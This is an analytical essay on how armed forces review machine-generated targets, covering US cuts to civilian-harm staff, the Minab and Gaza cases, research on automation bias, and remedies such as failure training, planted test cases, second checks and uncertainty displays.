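The United States had begun to build an organisation for this kind of checking. A 2022 plan assigned about 200 people to reduce civilian harm, according to ProPublica. Their job was to map where civilians lived and worked before an attack, help keep the list of protected sites current, and investigate afterwards. By March 2026, former staff told ProPublica, about 90 percent of the effort was gone. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, though the command had refilled "a handful" of posts for the Iran campaign.

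The DoD Inspector General (2026) confirmed much of this in May. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. Then senior officials proposed cutting the programme, and the work stalled or went backwards before the secretary announced a decision. The Army stopped paying for a platform to collect data on civilian harm and for instructors in "red teaming", in which an independent group challenges a plan, partly to avoid misidentifying targets. The Joint Staff objected to several of the report's conclusions, and a former official from the programme told The Intercept (2026) that the report was a "whitewash" that played down the damage.

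The cuts reduced the number of reviewers just as the number of targets rose, but that doesn't mean the cuts caused the deaths in Minab. The wrong entry had gone uncorrected for years, even while the programme was growing. Former staff said that under the plan they would have checked the list of protected sites as soon as commanders began preparing a campaign, which would have given them a good chance of finding the school. But in ProPublica's July report, current and former staff said it was impossible to know whether a larger team would have prevented civilian deaths in Iran.

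The loss is clearer after a strike than before one. On the day the inspector general's report came out, the commander running the war dismissed reports of civilian casualties and said the United States could not corroborate reported strikes on schools and hospitals. The abandoned database could have helped corroborate them. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", whoever or whatever made the decision.

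### Three explanations for a bad approval

At least three different failures can lead a reviewer to approve a wrong target under pressure, and they leave different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Gaza | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| An individual deferred to the machine | The reviewer could see contrary evidence and accepted the output anyway | Plausible from the officers' testimony | No public evidence |
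| The organisation set a low standard of review | Orders, habits or waivers that let targets through with little checking | Strong in the testimony; the military denies it | Three anonymous sources describe bypassed warnings |
| The reviewer saw only the wrong record | Everything on the reviewer's screen agreed with the error | Possible, if the source data were wrong | Well supported for the target database |

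The fault lies largely with the individual if another person with the same screen and orders would probably have refused the target. In Gaza, a more sceptical officer might have opened the raw intelligence, although the officers say that nobody required them to. The experiments with West Point cadets suggest that some people resist wrong advice much better than others, but the cadets had a picture that could prove the adviser wrong.

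Even a sceptical reviewer would have found little to question if he saw only the database entry for Minab. Having an hour instead of a minute would have helped only if he used it to look beyond the entry. An analyst trained to ask how old a source is and who last confirmed it might have done so. The written norms of intelligence work encourage those questions, but a target list compiled over decades may reach the reviewer without the answers.

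The organisational explanation seems the strongest for both cases on present evidence, which comes mainly from anonymous sources. In Minab it overlaps with the bad-record explanation, because the database contained the error, the alerts indicated that such errors were likely, and commanders reportedly decided that the schedule mattered more than finding them. A lawyer or analyst further down the chain of command might never have known about the warnings. The unpublished report could therefore be very useful if it shows whether the alerts appeared on the screens of everyone who handled the target or only in messages to senior commanders.

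## Can training and procedure make people readier to overrule a machine?

After a wrongful strike or shootdown, armed forces usually promise better training. Training improves oversight only if it leads reviewers to reject more of the machine's wrong outputs without an equal rise in rejections of correct ones.

Little of the evidence on remedies comes from soldiers. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. Eleven were in healthcare and only five or six in defence (the review's text and table differ). Nearly half the participants were the 9,000 members of the public whom Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about aircraft. The review left out fieldwork and interviews, so it provides little evidence of how well a remedy would last in a working unit.

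| Remedy | Where most of the evidence comes from | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on failures | Engineering students | Helps with the kind of failure practised |
| Longer time in post | Doctors and nurses | Expertise reduces errors but leaves many |
| Training juniors to challenge seniors | Airlines, navies, simulated teams | Classroom courses failed in two studies of ships' crews |
| Seeded errors | Airport baggage screening | Measures vigilance; little public evidence on target reviewers |
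| Independent second checks | Medicine and laboratory studies | Depends on the second person judging first |
| Near-miss reporting | Civil aviation | Reveals faults but does not fix them |
| Displays that show uncertainty | Mostly laboratory studies | Conflicting |

### Practice on failures

Letting people see a machine fail is much more effective than warning them that it can. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail, but only half saw it fail in training, when it raised no alarm for two of ten faults.

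In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed one. Of the students who had only been warned, 80 percent overlooked the fault, compared with 18 percent of those who had seen the aid fail in training. Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance. When the aid missed another fault later, the two groups did about equally well. The first group had learned from one real failure what the second had learned in training, but a weapons crew that learns this way may kill someone in the process.

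The practice did not help students catch a different kind of error, a wrong diagnosis. When the aid gave one at the end of the test, 74 percent of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. A fifth of those who followed it had looked up all the information they needed to prove it wrong. An earlier experiment by the same laboratory found the reverse. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but they did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent.

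This suggests that drilling an air defence crew on false missile tracks would do little to prepare it for an IFF set that has stopped working. Instructors would need to stage each main type of failure. The Army's decision to teach Patriot crews about the 2003 shootdowns was therefore sensible but narrow.

An older review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, is more pessimistic. It concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that both experts and beginners show it. MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, describes an experiment by Riley in which a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid throughout a period when it was failing. The student experiment fits the review's conclusion better than it first appears, because its training did nothing to stop people from following bad advice.

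The order in which trainees see a system's strengths and weaknesses also affects how much they rely on it. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. An instructor who starts with failures will probably need to rebuild some trust afterwards.

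### Longer time in post

Romeo and Conti find broad agreement that professional experience is the best protection against automation bias, but the protection is far from complete. In one study they review, 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's help. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced.

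Knowledge of the task seems to protect people from accepting wrong advice. Among 210 nurses and physicians who assessed wounds, those with specific training in wound care were less likely to agree with a false recommendation. A longer posting would help a target reviewer who spent it studying buildings and vehicles, but perhaps not one who spent it approving a program's labels. The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice without any service experience, so time in post is not the only way to acquire the skill.

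Armed forces also have a reason not to assign their most expert people to work with such software, since part of its appeal is that it lets less experienced people do the job. Thom Hawkins, who works on AI for the US Army, wrote for the Modern War Institute that a person expert enough to audit a system's output is rarely the one paired with it. He suspects that an inexperienced leader will defer to the system more than an experienced one would.

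### Teaching people to object

High-reliability organisations do dangerous work with very few accidents. The standard example is the flight deck of an aircraft carrier, where crews launch and land jets in a small space full of fuel and weapons. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, who studied US carriers in the 1980s, found that even the most junior sailor on deck was expected to halt flight operations without asking permission if they saw a danger. The Navy did not punish sailors who turned out to be wrong.

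Carriers keep up these habits even though their people rotate quickly. Rochlin and colleagues thought the turnover even helped, because it forced the ship to train constantly and spread good methods around the fleet. Still, a common objection is that other units rotate their people too often to copy these habits. This is a fair worry about Patriot batteries, because a crew has to know what normal looks like to notice that something is off, and each newcomer starts without that knowledge.

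Lack of feedback may be the greater obstacle. A carrier's crew handles dozens of aircraft a day and sees a mistake almost at once, but a missile battery may wait months for a real target, and a targeting staff may never learn what it hit. The failures to speak up in the Gettysburg case showed that a carrier crew's habits do not spread easily even within its strike group.

Airlines use crew resource management courses to train junior crew members to voice doubts and captains to listen. Navies have adapted these courses for ships' bridges, with disappointing results. *Effectiveness of a simulator-based bridge resource management training module*, a study in the German Navy, cites two earlier evaluations of classroom courses taken over from aviation. One found no effect on performance or behaviour, and the other found none even on what participants knew or believed. Both sets of evaluators blamed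 the courses for relying too much on aviation material and too little on what bridge teams needed.

Training people to work as a team looks more promising than teaching them about the machine. In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues studied thirty teams of three, in which one member was a researcher's accomplice playing an autonomous agent. Teams trained to pass on information in time communicated and performed better when conditions got worse. Training about the agent's shortcomings seemed to make expectations more realistic, but apparently did not improve performance. In a related experiment with simulated drones, Johnson and colleagues found that teams trained in coordination more often overcame some of the agent's failures. Knowing a machine's limits may be of little use to a crew that has not practised what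 to say when the machine goes wrong.

### Testing the reviewers

Airports test baggage screeners with software that inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag and then tells the screener whether he caught it. This gives screeners practice at spotting threats they would otherwise almost never see. They need it because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 laboratory study, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did.

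The same method could work for people who review a machine's targets. Suppose a reviewer sees 50 targets a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, so she sees a real error about once every 20 days. If her unit adds one planted error a day, she sees about 21 wrong targets in that time instead of one. After three months, the unit has a usable estimate of what share of errors she catches.

Planted cases present two difficulties. Reviewers may learn to recognise them, and their scores will then overstate how well they review real cases. A planted target must also never reach a weapon, so a unit would be wise to use old cases or rehearsals, or to have the software withdraw the target as soon as the reviewer decides. No armed force appears to have published results from such a scheme.

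Without some test of this kind, a service can only count hours of instruction. After collisions in 2017 killed 17 sailors, the US Navy planned to triple the hours its officers spent learning to drive ships. GAO's *Navy Readiness*, a report by Congress's audit office, found that the Navy had no plan to test those skills routinely. Judgment about an algorithm is harder to test than ship-handling, so it is probably tested even less.

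### Second checks and near misses

Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. A second reviewer added as a safeguard can therefore make the same mistake as the first if both start from the machine's answer.

It helps to have people judge before they see the machine's answer. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which participants assessed a defendant's guilt, and those who saw the AI's suggestion first were much more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. In a study of medical diagnosis, however, showing the AI's answer first improved accuracy overall, while doctors who judged first sometimes clung to their own mistakes. For a planned strike on a building, where a wrong approval is usually worse than a delay, the second reviewer should probably study the picture before seeing its label. This takes more of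 the reviewer's time, which is scarce in a busy headquarters.

Near-miss reporting lets an organisation learn from errors that happened to do no harm. Civil aviation has long encouraged it by letting pilots report in confidence, with some protection from penalties. The Patriot force had plenty of near misses to learn from. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) recounts that on 25 March 2003, between the two fatal shootdowns, a Patriot battery locked its radar onto an American F-16, and the pilot attacked the battery. The Army also knew before the war that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but it treated this as a software problem and kept saying that a technical fix was close, instead of telling operators about the weakness. More reports would have achieved little while the Army was not acting on those it had.

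On Gettysburg, the problem was instead that nobody had properly reported the faults. A reporting scheme might have helped, as long as crews were not punished for admitting that their ship was unfit.

### Displays that show uncertainty

The evidence on displays looks contradictory. Slides published by the US National Academies summarise 15 studies of "automation transparency", which includes telling people how a system works and how it could fail. In 12 of the studies, transparency reduced the harm done when the automation failed, and it did not make matters worse in any of them. But Romeo and Conti find that explanations often make people trust wrong advice more, and that offering several kinds of explanation does not help.

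The two reviews' findings may differ partly because they cover different things. A light that shows a dead sensor gives the crew new information about the machine's condition, while a paragraph on why the software called a lorry a launcher mostly makes the label more persuasive. Gettysburg's crew needed information about the machine's condition and did not have it.

More detailed advice can also change how much people rely on a machine without improving their judgment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment, participants overrode the AI in 30.5 percent of trials. About two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice, though that proportion depends partly on how often the AI was right. More detailed displays changed how often people accepted good advice, but did not help them tell it from bad advice. In a study that Romeo and Conti include, 160 students took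 part in a simulation of uncrewed vehicles, and feedback on whether their trust was well calibrated worked no better.

Displays that demand more effort from users have done better. Buçinca and colleagues had 199 people choose ingredient substitutes with an AI's help. Some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, ask for it, or answer before seeing it. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who only received explanations, but they liked the system less. Jovchevski and colleagues want to add similar steps to military decision aids. Their proposals include a "reflection machine" that questions the operator about a decision, and a display of "defeaters", meaning evidence against the recommendation.

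The obvious problem with friction is that users resist it. Pilots switched off early ground-warning systems that annoyed them, and a staff with 400 targets to approve may click through a question meant to make them reflect as fast as any other box. Designers may get further by keeping the evidence visible. In a study of hiring decisions, Kupfer and colleagues found that people checked less when a dashboard condensed everything about a candidate into a single score. Kahn and colleagues also call for consistency between versions, so that an upgrade does not change what a familiar display means, and for a warning to existing users when it does.

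### Who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who work with automation often end up protecting the machine instead. When the system fails, people blame the nearest operator, who had little control over it, and the technology keeps its reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that the automatic safety system had started, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and the indicator the operators relied on was misleading. She sees a similar pattern in the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Attention soon turned to the safety driver, although Uber had disabled the car's own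 emergency braking.

Elish does not claim this always happens. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the story became public, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Military inquiries cleared the crew that shot down the Tornado but faulted the tactical director in the F/A-18 case.

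Fear of blame could lead an operator to check the machine more carefully or to agree with it because that is safer, depending on which mistake would bring him more blame. Suppose he thinks only about his career. If he expects equal blame for approving a wrong target and for refusing a right one, he should refuse whenever he thinks the machine is more likely wrong than right. If "the system recommended it" cuts his blame for a bad approval to a third, he should refuse only when he is more than 75 percent sure that the machine is wrong. If a bad approval would instead bring him three times as much blame as a bad refusal, the threshold falls to 25 percent.

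Hawkins describes the commander's position in similar terms. The commander can reject the analysis and see his own judgment lead to casualties, or accept it and find that the computer was wrong. If both choices are equally dangerous for him, he has a motive to check the analysis, but he can act on it only if he has time and something to check against. Without these, fear puts him under more stress but gives him no more information.

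Experiments on accountability have had mixed results. Kupfer and colleagues found that emphasising people's responsibility did not make them check more, whereas telling them that the AI could make errors did. Romeo and Conti conclude that accountability lacks support as a remedy, but they reviewed only work since 2015. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that people showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The effect of accountability may therefore depend on what people have to answer for. For example, an officer who must justify each refusal of a machine's recommendation, but not each approval, will learn to approve the recommendations.

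### Training or design?

Some researchers are optimistic that education can help. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, want armed forces to teach operators about the machine's limits and about their own tendency to take more risks when they feel safe. They point to military aviation, where crews train and face evaluation all year, and propose monitoring AI operators in the same way. They would also introduce AI gradually, starting in training. Kahn adds that armed forces control their users far more than companies do, through testing, doctrine and drill, and could end up managing these risks better than industry.

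Most of this argument relies on analogy. Christianson and colleagues draw on road safety, but a driver who learns to follow less closely can clearly see the car ahead, while an operator may not see a machine's error as clearly. The advantage Kahn describes is real, but an army can use it badly. The US Army used doctrine and drill to teach Patriot crews to trust their system.

Bode and Watts doubt that any training can make up for the understanding operators lose to automation. They catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied four that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. Like Hawley, they argue that an operator who only monitors the machine no longer understands it well enough to spot a mistake, which leaves him with a role that is "minimal but impossibly complex". They consider rigorous training necessary but "not a panacea".

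Bode and Watts's evidence consists of failures, so it can't show how often operators in the same position made the right decision. One of their cases also fits the argument poorly. In January 2020 an Iranian battery shot down a Ukrainian airliner after mistaking it for a cruise missile. Bode and Watts think the battery was probably in manual mode, since an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have confused them. If so, the crew made the mistake with less automation involved.

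The two camps disagree less than you would think from their titles, because each is right about a different kind of work. Training can help a reviewer who has minutes or hours and can consult a source other than the machine, but it can do very little for one who has seconds and one screen. Bode and Watts's standard for human control includes access to other sources, along with an understanding of the system and of the situation. Even a better-educated crew would need someone to provide those sources.

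When time is very short, a human check can itself be dangerous. An article in War on the Rocks argues that having a human in the loop sometimes works less well than having none, as when ships defend themselves against incoming missiles. If Patriot crews had refused every engagement in 2003, they would have saved three airmen but let nine ballistic missiles through. In February 1991, a software fault kept a Patriot battery from engaging a Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia. A crew that hesitated because it distrusted the system could produce the same result.

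In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026), who directs research at the US Army War College, suggests an alternative to choosing between fixing the person and fixing the machine. He thinks armed forces ask too often whether a model is reliable and too seldom whether the people and the machine together suit the situation. Reliability is a good test for what he calls puzzles, such as identifying a vehicle, which have a right answer, but a poor one for mysteries, such as what the enemy intends, where even a good plan may fail. He also cites the argument that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching it.

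Commanders would instead ask whether the team notices what matters, explains it plausibly, and changes its mind when events prove it wrong. They would ask again in each round of decisions, since a team suited to last month's battle may not suit this one. Pfaff reports no trial of the idea, and his criteria would need numbers before an inspector could use them. His comparison with predators, which need not catch everything they chase, is also a poor guide to choosing targets, because a mistaken strike, unlike a failed hunt, harms others.

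Still, the Patriot problem was one of poor fit more than poor reliability. The software and crews were prepared for a heavy missile salvo and badly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. Retraining the crews, a working IFF system or a different firing mode would each have improved the fit.
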